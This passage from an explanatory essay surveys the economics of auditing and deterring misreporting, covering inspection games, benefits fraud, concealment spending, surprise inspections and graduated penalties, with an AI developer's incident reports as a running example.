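At F = 50, the auditor needs an average of 1.62 checks per report, and more than 60 per cent of them go to the form that is hardest to detect. At F = 40, a developer that prepares the test still expects to gain 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2 even if the auditor checks every time. A better check that raised d from 0.2 to just over 0.25 would remove that gain. If every visit has to cover all three forms, the auditor must visit as often as the hardest form to detect requires, which at F = 50 is every time.

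Now suppose F = 50 and the auditor can afford only one check per report. It can divide its checks equally between the three forms, or use the formula, which gives u = 3.6:

| Form | Probability, equal division | Developer's profit | Probability, equalising rule | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False figure | 0.33 | −5.0 | 0.14 | 3.6 |
| Omission | 0.33 | 1.3 | 0.22 | 3.6 |
| Prepared test | 0.33 | 6.7 | 0.64 | 3.6 |

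Under the equal division, the developer prepares the test and expects to earn 6.7. The equalising rule almost halves the profit from its best lie. A developer that cares only about money will still lie, but one that values its honesty at 4 will now tell the truth.

The auditor could also steer the developer towards a particular lie, as the benefits agency did. If the auditor never looks for omissions, an omission is worth 8 to the developer. To make the other two lies worth less than that, the auditor has to look for false figures in just over 4 per cent of reports and for prepared tests in just over 20 per cent. About one check for every four reports is then enough to make the developer leave out incidents and run the test properly. This is worth doing only if an omission causes much less harm than a prepared test.

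### When the firm moves first

*Combatting Misreporting Fraud in Government Benefits Programs* (Jalota, Tsao and Pavone, 2026) reverses the order of moves, so that users of a benefits programme first choose how often to lie. The administrator knows this rate, but not which claims are false, and audits only if it expects to gain more than the audit costs. Users can therefore lie at a rate just below the one that would make auditing worthwhile.

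Suppose a share q_high of users is entitled to a high benefit and a share q_low to a low one, and that low-benefit users falsely claim the high benefit with probability r. An audit costs c. Let k be everything the administrator collects when it catches a lie, which means the fine plus the overpayment it avoids. (Jalota and colleagues use k for the fine alone and add the overpayment separately.) Auditing every high claim would cost c × (q_high + q_low × r) and bring in k × q_low × r. The administrator has no reason to audit as long as

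k × q_low × r ≤ c × (q_high + q_low × r).

Users raise r until the two sides are equal, which gives

r = c × q_high / ((k − c) × q_low),

or r = 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

In an invented example, an audit costs c = 50 and brings in k if it catches a false claim. The shares of high-benefit and low-benefit users are q_high = 0.75 and q_low = 0.25. Low-benefit users lie with probability 0.33 if k = 500 and 0.16 if k = 1,000. Out of 1,000 users, 750 make honest high claims, and about 83 others make false ones if k = 500, or about 39 if k = 1,000. At k = 500, one high claim in ten is false, so an audit brings in 50 on average, which only covers its cost. In this case the administrator does not audit anyone, but the possibility of an audit keeps two-thirds of the low-benefit users honest.

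A larger fine reduces lying here, unlike in the basic inspection game, because the administrator keeps the fine, so its benefit B from a detection is k. The share of high claims that are false is then c/k, so doubling k halves it.

Suppose instead that the fine went to the treasury, and the administrator counted only the overpayment it avoided, say 100. It would then audit only if more than half of the high claims were false. Even if every low-benefit user lied, only a quarter of the high claims would be false, so they could all lie without being audited, whatever the fine. The effect of fines on lying therefore depends on whether the body that decides on audits counts the fines as its own gain.

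Moving second costs this administrator little. With an overpayment of 100 and k = 500, it could deter all lying by committing to audit just over one high claim in five, which would cost about 7,500 per 1,000 users. If it moves second, it spends nothing on audits and loses about 8,300 in overpayments. In the earlier inspection game, lack of commitment multiplied the auditor's losses by five, but that auditor gained nothing from fines and lost more from a misreport than the firm gained.

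The model assumes that the administrator knows how often each user lies. This might be reasonable for a firm that has filed hundreds of reports, but it is harder to believe for someone who makes one claim. Jalota and colleagues also consider users who take the audit rule as given and cannot change it by lying less. The paper's upper limits on lying and overpayment still hold in that case, although some audits may take place.

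The same assumption explains why their administrator needs only a tiny budget. It can spot a user who starts lying more than the others and spend its whole budget on auditing that user. In the example, it needs only enough money to audit one user with probability 100/500, or one in five, however many users there are. If users can coordinate in groups, the budget has to grow with the size of the largest group. Das and colleagues' agency needs hundreds of audits because it cannot tell which people in the crowd are lying more than usual.

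Jalota and colleagues apply their model to a programme that pays the commuting costs of federal employees in Washington, D.C. Government investigators estimated that about a quarter of the money claimed in 2006 was potentially fraudulent, which comes to about $83,000 a month for 4,000 employees. The simulation assumes true monthly costs of $50 or $105, a fine of $300 and an audit cost of $25 to $125. The administrator's audit budget and the remaining overpayments totalled less than $83,000 in every case, even when up to 150 employees could coordinate.

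The paper's formulas put the total at about $31,000 a month if half of the employees have low costs and an audit costs $75, compared with $110,000 if all the low-cost employees lied freely. The simulation takes the fine from a US customs penalty and assumes that employees respond to incentives exactly as the model predicts, so it shows only that the scheme could pay for itself.

Computer scientists study similar problems, which they call strategic classification. For example, an algorithm uses self-reported information to decide who gets a loan, and applicants change what they report to get approved. Estornell and colleagues have studied how audits can encourage applicants to report honestly and to improve their real finances instead of misreporting them. Jalota and colleagues point out that the auditor in that work has a budget but pays nothing for each audit within it, so it always uses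 the whole budget, and applicants do not need to know how large it is. In their own model, the administrator saves money by not auditing, and users take advantage of this.

### Detection without punishment

Jalota and colleagues solve their model with tools from Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender commits to a rule for what it will report, and a receiver who knows the rule sees the report and then decides what to do. Ederer and Min (2022), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, let the receiver sometimes detect a lie. They find that the sender lies more when detection improves.

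For example, suppose a firm submits 100 products to a regulator, and 25 of them are safe. The regulator knows how often the firm lies, and approves a product that the firm calls safe if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. If the regulator can't detect any false reports, the firm can call 25 unsafe products safe along with the 25 safe ones, and the regulator approves all 50. If the regulator detects half of all false reports, the firm can call 50 unsafe products safe. The regulator detects 25 of these but still approves the other 25, because they are mixed with the 25 safe ones.

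| Detection rate | False reports | Detected | Unsafe products approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.67 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 75 | 60 | 15 |

Better detection does not help the regulator until the firm is lying about every unsafe product. Beyond that point, further improvements reduce the number of unsafe products that get through, because the firm cannot lie about any more of them.

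The firm behaves this way because, when a lie is detected, it loses only the approval of that product. If each detected lie also brought a penalty, telling more lies would put the firm at risk of more penalties, and the deterrence condition would apply again. An auditor that can reject false reports but not punish them should therefore expect to catch more lies as its methods improve, and should not take the higher count as proof that fewer lies go undetected.

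### Tolerating some forms and pursuing others

In the examples above, an auditor that could not stop all lying directed liars to the least harmful lie. Carbonara, Curry and colleagues examine a similar policy for tax avoidance in *Institutional flexibility in tax law and enforcement* (2024). They note that the US Internal Revenue Service publishes some of the features likely to trigger an audit. Taxpayers can infer from these which avoidance methods it tolerates.

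In their model, an accounting firm designs avoidance methods and sells them to two groups of clients, one of which gains more from avoidance than the other. The firm cannot tell which group a client belongs to, so it offers an expensive method that saves more tax and a cheaper one that saves less, and lets clients choose. An audited client loses the tax saving but pays no further penalty.

Auditing a method's users makes the method less valuable to clients, so the firm makes it smaller. If the government audits users of both methods equally, both methods shrink. If it audits only users of the large method, that method shrinks by the same amount and the small one keeps its original size.

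To see when selective audits are better, suppose the two groups are equally large, and a method of size s saves a client 10s in the first group and 8s in the second. Suppose also that it costs the firm s²/2 to provide (all these figures are invented). Carbonara and colleagues' formulas then give:

| Policy | Size of large method | Size of small method | Expected tax lost per pair of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
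| No audits | 10 | 6 | 148 |
| Audit 10% of all users | 9 | 5.4 | 120 |
| Audit 20% of large-method users only | 8 | 6 | 112 |

The two audit policies use the same number of audits, but the selective one loses less tax. The firm also spends less on providing avoidance methods, which Carbonara and colleagues count as a waste of resources.

However, the government can audit the large method too much. As it audits that method more, the firm makes it smaller and cheaper, until clients in the second group would rather buy it than the small method intended for them. In the example, this happens once the government audits more than about 23 per cent of the large method's users. The firm can then no longer sell two methods, and may offer a single one to everybody. At an audit rate of 30 per cent, that method has a size of about 7. Clients in the first group avoid less tax than they did at 20 per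 cent, but clients in the second group use a larger method than they would have with no audits. Carbonara and colleagues find that total avoidance can be higher or lower than under equal audits.

The case for tolerance therefore depends on the tolerated form of misreporting staying small. In this model, it stays small only because the firm has a reason to keep the two methods apart. Many of the methods are also arguably legal, whereas an auditor would find it harder to justify tolerating a known kind of false statement, and other firms might start making the same statement.

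### Firms that claim to belong to the tolerated group

A policy that treats some reports more leniently gives firms a reason to imitate those reports. *Optimal Hybrid Tax Enforcement* (Hämäläinen, Ferraz and Castillo Ramos, 2026) studies this problem for a tax authority that sorts firms into classes using information the firms supply. Each firm reports its profit and its class, and can lie about both. The authority can audit the firm's profit, which is expensive, or check its class, which is cheaper. If it finds that the firm lied about its class, it also audits the firm's profit.

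Within each class, the authority uses the threshold rule described earlier. It audits profit reports below a cut-off at the rate 1/m and ignores the rest, so firms with profits above the cut-off report exactly the cut-off. In an invented example, the cut-off is 20 for research firms and 40 for ordinary firms. An ordinary firm with a profit of 60 would report 40, but if nobody checks its class, it can call itself a research firm and report only 20. It needs both lies, because it would risk a profit audit if it reported 20 as an ordinary firm, and would gain nothing if it called itself a research firm but still reported 40.

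To prevent this, the authority has to check either the profit or the class for every kind of report below the highest cut-off, which Hämäläinen and colleagues call the verification frontier. In the example, the frontier is 40, so the authority audits the profits of ordinary firms that report less than 40 and research firms that report less than 20. It checks the class, rather than the profit, of research firms that report between 20 and 40. With m = 4, it selects one in four reports in each of these ranges.

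The authority can end up making many class checks, even if each one is cheap. Every research firm with a profit above 20 reports exactly 20, so all of them, even one that earns 200, fall into the range where the authority checks classes. The authority could avoid these checks by raising the research cut-off to 40, but it would then need more profit audits. For some classes, raising the cut-off is cheaper, so the authority stops treating them differently.

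The best cut-offs depend on how much extra tax each additional audit brings in. When the authority raises a cut-off slightly, all the firms above it report a little more profit, but the authority needs to do extra audits only near the cut-off. Hämäläinen and colleagues measure this return by multiplying the marginal tax rate at the cut-off by the ratio of firms above it to firms at it. If the return falls as profits rise, different classes may get different cut-offs. If it rises, the authority should either audit a class's profits all the way up to the frontier or not audit them at all. Classes whose profits are not audited still need class checks, because otherwise firms from other classes would claim to belong to them.

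In a numerical illustration with three classes, Hämäläinen and colleagues compare the tax that the authority fails to collect under four policies:

| Policy | Uncollected tax |
|---|---|
| Ignore the classes | 0.151 |
| Use the classes, if firms report them honestly | 0.140 |
| Use the classes and check them | 0.148 |
| Use the classes without checking them | 0.186 |

Using firms' reported classes without checking them is about 23 per cent worse than ignoring them, because every firm claims to be in the most lenient class. Checking the classes makes the information useful again, but lying still removes about two-thirds of the benefit that honest information would bring, even though a class check costs only 3 per cent as much as a profit audit. In another example, where a class check costs almost as much as a profit audit, the authority does best to ignore the classes.

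These figures come from a model in which both kinds of check always succeed. If checks can fail, class checks are affected more, because the authority has to notice the false class and then find the hidden profit. If these two steps succeed 80 and 90 per cent of the time, a class check leads to a penalty 72 per cent of the time, so the authority has to carry out more class checks.

Under the model, the authority may also be able to tell from firms' reports whether it checks classes often enough. If it does, many firms should still report profits exactly at the cut-offs, because the authority has chosen not to pursue profits above them, but firms should not move into lenient classes they do not belong to. Hämäläinen and colleagues suggest that authorities may be checking too little where researchers have found firms relabelling their expenses to get better tax treatment.

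## Do larger fines still deter when a firm can pay to hide its misreport?

A firm pays a fine only if an auditor catches it, and it can spend money to make getting caught less likely. When Volkswagen's executives learned that a new engine would break US emission rules, the company wrote software to evade the tests instead of fitting better equipment. Members of price-fixing cartels use unregistered phones and encrypted messages, and often meet in Switzerland. A larger fine makes this spending more worthwhile. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik 1990) showed that the largest possible fine is therefore not necessarily the best one, contrary to Becker's advice.

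### How concealment weakens a fine

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a firm can buy any amount a of concealment at a price of k per unit, and that this leaves a detection rate of d = e^(−a). Each unit then cuts the detection rate by about 63 per cent. A firm that misreports expects to pay

k × a + p × F × e^(−a).

It buys concealment until one more unit would cost as much as it saves. This happens at a = ln(pF/k), as long as pF is larger than k. The firm's total expected cost is then

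k × (1 + ln(pF/k)),

and the misreport does not pay if this is at least g. With k = 1 and an audit probability of one in five, the result is:

| Penalty F | pF | Spending on concealment | Detection rate | Expected penalty | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 1.6 | 0.20 | 1 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 10 | 2.3 | 0.10 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 20 | 3.0 | 0.05 | 1 | 4.0 |
| 273 | 55 | 4.0 | 0.018 | 1 | 5.0 |

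When the firm can pay to hide its misreport, doubling the penalty from 50 to 100 raises its cost of misreporting only from 3.3 to 4.0. Deterring a misreport worth 5 takes a penalty of about 273, compared with 25 if the firm could not hide anything. For a misreport worth 10, pF, the expected penalty without concealment, would have to be about 8,100.

That last figure depends on the assumption that the firm can keep lowering the detection rate indefinitely. Suppose instead that the rate can never fall below 5 per cent, perhaps because there is always some chance that an employee will talk. Once the firm reaches that limit, raising the penalty deters as it normally would, and a pF of about 140 deters the misreport worth 10. To judge whether a large fine will work, an auditor therefore needs to know the lowest detection rate the firm could reach, however much it spent.

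The price of concealment, k, matters even more. Doubling it from 1 to 2 cuts the penalty needed to deter a misreport worth 5 from 273 to about 45. *Detection Avoidance* (Sanchirico 2006) argues for raising this price through evidence-gathering procedures that exploit the limits of memory and the difficulty of keeping accomplices together. The alternative, punishing concealment itself, gives the firm a reason to hide the concealment too.

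### Profits, detections and waste

Larger fines affect the firm's profit, the number of misreports auditors catch, and the amount the firm spends on hiding misreports. Arguments about fines often confuse these effects.

Raising the fine always lowers the profit from a given misreport, even if the firm responds by hiding it better. Sanchirico explains that if better hiding were worth more than it cost, the firm would already have bought it under the old fine. For a small increase in the fine, the firm's adjustment therefore makes no difference to its profit, and it loses the increase multiplied by its chance of being caught. (Economists call this the envelope theorem.) In the example, that chance falls from 2 per cent when F is 50 to 1 per cent when F is 100, so each additional dollar of fine deters less as the fine grows.

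Larger fines can reduce the number of detections without reducing the number of misreports. In the example, the auditor catches 20 of every 1,000 misreports when the penalty is 50, and 10 when it is 100. An agency that doubled its fines and then caught half as many firms might conclude that misreporting had halved, when firms had only become better at hiding misreports. More audits would not reveal the error in this example, because a firm that expects twice as many audits hides enough to halve the chance that each audit detects its misreport. The overall chance of catching a misreport therefore stays at k/F, whatever the audit probability. This exact cancellation depends on the formula chosen for d.

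Money spent on hiding a misreport is wasted from society's point of view, whereas a fine only transfers money from the firm to the government. At a penalty of 50, the firm in the example expects to pay 1 in fines and spends 2.3 on concealment. Both expenses deter misreporting, since a dollar spent on avoiding a fine costs the firm as much as a dollar paid in fines.

Sanchirico collects evidence that the costs of hiding wrongdoing are substantial. By the US government's account, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen deleted at least three times as many electronic files as usual around the time it learned of an official inquiry into its client Enron. (The Supreme Court later overturned Andersen's conviction because the jury instructions were too broad.) Firms also avoid creating evidence. The railway company Union Pacific told its accident investigators that documenting evidence extensively served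 no useful purpose. With fewer records, people forget what they agreed and have to redo work. Even a simple lie can take a lot of work, because a careful liar has to check every fact an investigator might check later.

Tabbach's *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance* defends some spending on avoiding punishment. Offenders bear this expense themselves, which helps deter them, so it may replace a punishment that costs society more, such as prison. The argument is weaker when the alternative is a fine, which costs society little to collect.

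### Is the largest fine still the best?

Becker's advice to raise the fine and audit less still works in the example above. Concealment depends only on the product pF, so if the auditor doubles F and halves p, the firm hides as much as before and the auditor saves half of its audits. Malik's objection therefore holds only if firms hide more after the fine goes up and the audits go down, and the additional hiding costs more than the saved audits.

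Langlais (2006), in *Detection avoidance and deterrence*, examines the opposite case, in which offenders respond more to the frequency of punishment than to its severity, so they hide less when a large fine replaces frequent audits. This could happen if hiding consists mostly of preparing for audits, which is hardly worth doing when audits are rare. Langlais proves that the largest possible fine is then always efficient. In both this paper and the published version (2008), the authorities may catch fewer offenders under this policy while more people offend. But the number of offences may be closer to the ideal, because the best policy does not always deter every offence.

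How offenders protect themselves also matters. In Langlais (2007), *Too much or not enough crimes?*, offenders shield their illegal gains so that they can keep them if caught, rather than lowering their chance of being caught. In that model, a fine below the maximum is never optimal.

Malik's argument also depends on some offenders remaining undeterred. If the fine deters everybody, nobody has anything to hide and the waste disappears. Kaplow's argument about risk, described earlier, has the same limit. According to *On avoidance activities in fishery enforcement models* (Jensen, Kronbak and Abildtrup, 2014), fines in Malik's model are costly only when they deter some people but not others. In the paper's own model of fishing, where one offender's illegal catch affects the others, fines can be costly even when they deter nobody.

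Malik also points out that an authority could reduce the waste by treating offenders differently. As Sanchirico explains it, a court that could see how much each offender gained could impose the largest fine on anyone whose gain was smaller than the harm, and no fine on the rest. The first group would stay honest, and the second would have no reason to hide. Sanchirico objects that offenders would instead hide evidence about the size of the gain and the harm.

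### Announced and surprise inspections

Whether the largest fine is best may depend on when the firm decides how much to hide. Dechenaux and Samuel (2016), in *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections*, model a regulator that chooses how often and how thoroughly to inspect and how large a fine to impose. The firm can spend money to avoid detection. They find that the largest fine is always best if inspections are a surprise, but may not be if the regulator announces them.

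The logarithmic example can illustrate why. Before a surprise inspection, the firm has to pay for concealment without knowing whether anyone will come, so its expected cost is 1 + ln(pF), as before (with k = 1). If the regulator announces inspections, the firm can wait for the announcement and pay for concealment only then. Its expected cost is p × (1 + ln F). Suppose the regulator wants to deter all misreports worth up to 2:

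| | Fine of 50 | Fine of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise inspections needed per 100 firms | 5.4 | 0.54 |
| Average spending on hiding by each undeterred firm | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Announced inspections needed per 100 firms | 41 | 28 |
| Average spending on hiding by each undeterred firm | 1.59 | 1.72 |

With surprise inspections, a fine ten times as large lets the regulator do a tenth as many inspections, and firms hide no more than before. The same increase lets the regulator cut announced inspections by only about a third, because each notified firm now prepares more thoroughly.

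If 60 of the 100 firms have so much to gain that they misreport anyway, their spending on hiding rises by about 8 in total, while the regulator carries out 13 fewer inspections. The larger fine is worthwhile only if an inspection costs more than about 0.6.

A surprise inspection also deters more than an announced one. At a fine of 50, the regulator needs about one-eighth as many surprise inspections to achieve the same deterrence.

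### Can a larger fine lead to worse misreporting?

A larger fine lowers the profit from every misreport, so it cannot tempt an honest firm to start misreporting if nothing else changes. But a firm that already misreports also chooses how much to misreport, and a larger fine can lead it to misreport more. *Deterrence and avoidance* (Nussim and Tabbach, 2009) shows that either harsher punishment or more enforcement can increase crime when offenders can pay to avoid punishment. Offenders can respond to a larger fine by committing less crime or by hiding it better, and better hiding can reduce the punishment they expect for additional crime.

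Suppose a firm can choose between a small misreport worth 4.5 and a large one worth 5, with concealment and audits as in the first example. The fines initially stand at 25 and 50:

| Fines for the small and large misreport | Profit from the small one | Profit from the large one |
|---|---|---|
| 25 and 50 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 75 and 100 (both raised by 50) | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 50 and 100 (both doubled) | 1.2 | 1.0 |

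The firm at first prefers the small misreport, but it switches to the large one if the government adds 50 to each fine. It then hides either misreport so well that the difference of 25 between the fines costs it only 0.3, less than the 0.5 it gains by choosing the large misreport. If the government doubles both fines instead, the firm stays with the small misreport. Without concealment, adding 50 to each fine would have deterred both misreports.

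*Crime and punishment: When tougher antitrust enforcement leads to higher overcharge* (Jensen, Kvaløy, Olsen and Sørgard, 2013) reaches a similar result for cartels. In its model, firms agree on how far to raise the price above its competitive level (the overcharge) and how much to spend on hiding the agreement. In every period, each member can report the cartel to the authorities in return for a reduced fine, under a leniency programme. The cartel survives only if every member earns at least as much by keeping quiet as by reporting.

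When the fine rises by the same amount for every overcharge, keeping quiet becomes less attractive to cartel members. To stop them from reporting, the cartel spends more on hiding, which makes detection less likely. The members can then expect to keep more of the profit from a high price, so they raise the overcharge. If the fine instead rises more steeply with the overcharge, the cartel lowers its price.

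This result depends on the leniency programme. Without one, a member's main temptation is to undercut the others and take their customers, and a higher overcharge makes this more tempting. A larger fine then always makes the cartel lower its overcharge to reduce the temptation. With leniency, a member that undercuts the others expects them to report, which would cost it the illegal profit, so the size of the overcharge no longer affects its decision to cheat. If firms can keep their illegal profits after detection, a higher overcharge again makes cheating more tempting, and the perverse effect becomes less likely.

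Jensen, Kvaløy and colleagues worry that governments have mostly raised fines in the wrong way. US guidelines, for example, set the base fine at 20 per cent of affected sales, with no estimate of how much the cartel overcharged. But their result is a theoretical possibility, and it depends, among other things, on a member doing better by joining the cartel and then reporting it than by never joining. This is a demanding condition, because it requires a very generous leniency programme, perhaps one that pays informers, or a member who gets some satisfaction from informing.

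Nussim and Tabbach suggest making the legal alternative more valuable, which avoids this risk. An offender then has more to lose by choosing crime, and both crime and hiding decline.

### Making it cheaper to come forward

An auditor can also make honesty less expensive for a firm that already has something to hide. In *Audit and Remediation Strategies in the Presence of Evasion Capabilities*, Wang, de Véricourt and Sun (2024) study a firm in which a problem, such as a product that turns out to violate emission limits, arises at an unpredictable time. Only the firm notices the problem, which keeps causing harm until somebody repairs it.

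The firm can report the problem and pay a charge, repair it quietly, or wait. It can also pay an amount h to hide the problem, which lowers the chance that an audit finds it from 1 to d. The auditor commits in advance to a rule for its audits and charges. It can audit at any time, and the firm pays a fine if an audit finds the problem.

Wang and colleagues prove that an optimal policy makes firms report every problem immediately. The auditor should threaten the largest fine the firm can pay, F, but never has to collect it. Malik's reasoning implies a limit on what the auditor can charge a firm for reporting. If hiding defeats every audit, a firm will hide a problem whenever reporting it costs more than h, the amount it would pay to hide it. The auditor therefore has to keep the charge at or below h and pay the rest of the repair bill itself.

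Some organisations already reward disclosure in this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations. The clothing company Levi's ends its contracts with suppliers that conceal breaches of its standards, but works with those that disclose them.

The best rule runs in cycles. Suppose F is $10 million, hiding costs $5 million and defeats every audit, a repair costs $8 million, and an audit costs $2 million. Problems arise once every five years on average, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. (These figures are invented, and the results follow from the paper's formulas.)

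The charge for reporting is about $4.3 million immediately after an audit, then grows at the interest rate for 1.6 years until it reaches $5 million. The auditor does not need to audit during this time, because the higher charge offsets the interest a firm saves by waiting.

The charge cannot rise above $5 million, since the firm would then prefer to hide the problem. From this point on, a firm that delays its report for a year saves about $0.5 million in interest. The auditor has to take this saving away. A firm caught without having hidden the problem pays $10 million instead of $5 million, so a 10 per cent chance of an audit each year is enough. In general, the yearly audit rate has to be

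interest rate × h / (F − h).

The auditor audits at random at this rate, and the first audit starts a new cycle.

Audits can work even though hiding defeats every one of them. A firm must spend $5 million on hiding to be safe from an audit, and reporting never costs more than that, so the firm does at least as well by reporting.

### When to schedule audits in advance

The best timing depends on how high the charge can go. If hiding is expensive and unreliable enough, the auditor can ignore it. The charge is then limited by the cost of a quiet repair or by the largest fine the firm can pay, whichever is lower. Continuing the example, suppose an audit still has a 30 per cent chance of finding a problem that the firm has hidden:

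| Repair cost | Detection rate after hiding | Charge for reporting | When the auditor audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 million | 0 | $4.3 million, rising to $5 million over 1.6 years | At random after that, with an average wait of 10 years |
| $8 million | 0.3 | $6.1 million, rising to $8 million over 2.6 years | At random after that, with an average wait of 2.5 years |
| $12 million | 0.3 | $6.6 million, rising to $10 million over 4.1 years | On a fixed date, after 4.1 years |

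In the last case, the charge rises to the full $10 million fine on the day of the audit. A firm that has kept quiet until then pays $10 million whether it reports or gets caught, so the audit is just threatening enough. In the other two cases, the charge stops below $10 million. An audit on a fixed date would then threaten the firm with a bigger loss than necessary, so the auditor can save money by auditing at random.

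Wang and colleagues prove that a fixed schedule is best only if a repair costs at least as much as the largest fine the firm can pay and hiding costs more than a threshold. This threshold falls as audits get better at finding hidden problems. In the last row of the table, the cost of hiding exceeds this threshold if an audit finds at least about a quarter of hidden problems.

This does not contradict the earlier advice to keep audit dates private. Burnat and Davidson's firm could exploit a known schedule because each round brought a new figure to report. Here the problem remains until someone fixes it. A firm that could cheaply fix it just before the audit would be more like Burnat and Davidson's, and random audits would then be best.

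When hiding is cheap but imperfect, the general problem is too hard to solve exactly. Wang and colleagues therefore consider only rules where the charge for reporting stays proportional to the expected penalty after hiding. The best of these rules also uses random audits. In their numerical example, as audits get better at finding hidden problems, the auditor first audits more often, because better audits can replace payments towards repairs, and then less often, because fewer audits are needed. The auditor's total cost falls throughout.

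If outsiders such as journalists and campaign groups sometimes discover the problem even when the firm has hidden it, this works like a free random audit, and the auditor can charge more for reporting. Wang and colleagues show that the best rule keeps the same form as long as such discoveries are not too frequent.

The auditor in this model has to know how much it costs the firm to hide a problem. If the auditor believes that hiding costs $5 million when it costs $3 million, it will set a charge for reporting of more than $4 million, and the firm will hide the problem instead of reporting it. Later audits would find nothing, as they would if the firm had no problem. An auditor who is unsure of the hiding cost therefore has reason to set the charge below its best estimate.

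## Should the penalty depend on the kind of misreport?

If every misreport carries the same penalty, the penalty deters least where audits are most likely to fail. Suppose an auditor runs each of three checks on half of all reports, and a developer loses 50 if a check finds a misreport. The gains and detection rates below come from the earlier example of dividing audits between three forms:

| Form | Gain g | Detection rate d | Profit if F = 50 | Penalty needed |
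|---|---|---|---|---|
| False figure | 10 | 0.9 | −12.5 | 22 |
| Omission | 8 | 0.4 | −2 | 40 |
| Prepared test | 10 | 0.2 | 5 | 100 |

The last column solves the deterrence condition for the penalty:

F = g / (p × d).

If the auditor catches a misreport one time in ten, the penalty has to be ten times the firm's gain to offset it. Economists call this factor the damages multiplier. It equals 1/(p × d), where p × d is the probability that the auditor catches the misreport.

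Actual fines are usually much smaller than the multiplier requires. *Six Degrees of Graduation* (Raskolnikov 2016) describes US civil tax penalties that run from zero to 75 per cent of the unpaid tax. A firm that is caught and pays the unpaid tax plus the highest fine loses 1.75 times what it saved, so the penalty deters it only if the chance of being caught is at least 57 per cent. With a fine of 20 per cent, the chance would have to be at least 83 per cent.

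### Why an authority cannot just apply the formula

An authority knows how often it audits, but it cannot observe d, because it sees only the misreports it catches. If it examines 100 reports and finds two prepared tests, those reports may have contained two in total (d = 1) or ten (d = 0.2). Under the formula, the penalty is five times as large in the second case.

The detection rate also depends on the penalty. In the earlier example of a firm that pays to hide a misreport worth 5, the detection rate was 0.20 at a penalty of 25. If the chance of an audit is one in five, the formula gives a penalty of 125. But at that penalty the firm would hide its misreport better, the detection rate would fall to 0.04, and misreporting would still be profitable.

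Even a correct average would be wrong for many individual cases. Raskolnikov points out that a tax authority is certain to notice missing income if someone else has reported the payment, but can hardly detect unreported tips. He cites Steven Klepper and Daniel Nagin, who found that taxpayers respond strongly to differences in the chance of detection between the lines of a tax return.

The formula also gives an odd result for some offences, such as speeding. The police are more likely to notice a driver going far above the limit than one going slightly above it, so under the formula the faster driver should face a smaller multiplier. But actual speeding fines rise with speed, and Raskolnikov calls the mismatch a persisting puzzle.

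An authority could instead base the penalty on an observable feature that tends to accompany a low detection rate. US tax law does this with disclosure. If a transaction has no economic substance apart from its tax benefit, the fine is 20 per cent of the unpaid tax for a taxpayer who disclosed it on the return and 40 per cent for one who did not. But this difference is small compared with how much hiding can reduce the chance of being caught. A taxpayer who is caught loses 1.4 times the tax instead of 1.2 times, so staying silent leaves the taxpayer better off on average if it cuts the chance of being caught by more than a seventh and costs nothing.

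### A penalty tied to the honest entries

Raskolnikov, in *Crime and Punishment in Taxation* (2006), proposed a penalty that rises automatically as detection gets harder. A false deduction is harder to spot among large honest deductions than among small ones, so he would increase the existing penalties by a fraction of the legitimate amount on the same line of the return.

Suppose a firm invents a deduction of $20,000, which saves it $6,000 in tax. It can put the deduction on a line with small honest deductions or on one with large ones. If an auditor finds it, the firm repays the tax and pays an equal fine. The new penalty adds a quarter of the honest deductions on that line (all figures are invented):

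| | Line with small deductions | Line with large deductions |
|---|---|---|
| Honest deductions | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| Chance of being caught | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Existing penalty | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Expected loss under the existing penalty | $6,000 | $1,200 |
| Added penalty | $2,500 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss under both penalties | $7,250 | $6,200 |

Under the existing penalty, the firm hides the false deduction among the large honest ones and expects to gain $4,800. With the added penalty, it loses money on either line. The authority does not have to estimate the chance of catching the firm, because an auditor who finds the false deduction also sees the honest ones around it.

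The scheme works only to the extent that the size of the honest entry predicts how hard the misreport is to detect. If the firm's chance of being caught on the second line were 0.05 instead of 0.1, its expected loss would be $3,100 and it would still cheat. The scheme also can't set a penalty when a firm leaves income off its return, because there is no honest deduction beside the omission to base the penalty on. Raskolnikov expects the scheme to affect evasion less than avoidance.

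A similar penalty could apply to the AI developer that listed three serious incidents among thirty minor ones, and it would grow with the number of honest entries that helped to hide the three. However, a developer that records every minor incident would then risk a larger penalty for a single wrong classification than one that records few. If it feared that an auditor would mistake an error for a lie, it would have a reason to record fewer minor incidents.

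### Charging extra for concealment

An authority that cannot tell how well firms hide their misreports may still be able to tell how a particular firm hid one after catching it. Stanley (1995), in *Optimal Penalties for Concealment of Crime*, proposes basing the penalty on how the offender concealed the offense. His model is close to Malik's, except that the authority observes how much a detected offender spent on concealment.

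Stanley starts from any set of penalties under which offenders pay to hide. He keeps the penalty for a hidden offence the same and lowers the penalty for an open one until an offender is slightly better off not hiding. Offending then costs almost exactly as much as before, so the same people offend, but society gains because they no longer waste money on concealment.

In the earlier logarithmic example, with a penalty of 50 and a one-in-five chance of an audit, a firm that misreported spent 2.3 on concealment and expected to pay 1 in penalties, 3.3 in total. Suppose the authority keeps the penalty of 50 for hidden misreports but charges just under 16.5 for open ones. A firm that misreports openly then expects to pay a fifth of that, just under 3.3, which is less than it would spend by hiding, so firms stop hiding. The authority now catches 20 per cent of misreports instead of 2 per cent,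 although firms misreport as much as before.

Stanley's condition concerns the offender's total cost, so the expected penalty can fall as concealment increases, as long as spending on concealment rises by more than the expected penalty falls.

The argument depends on the authority being able to recognise concealment, and Stanley's advice varies with the device:

| Device | Legitimate use? | Easy to recognise after detection? | Stanley's advice |
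|---|---|---|---|
| Radar detector | No | Yes | Ban or tax it, and raise the fine if a speeding driver used one |
| Forged identity document | No | No | Ban or tax it |
| Encryption software | Yes | Yes | Allow it, but raise the penalty if an offender used it |
| Soft-soled shoes | Yes | No | Apply the ordinary penalty |

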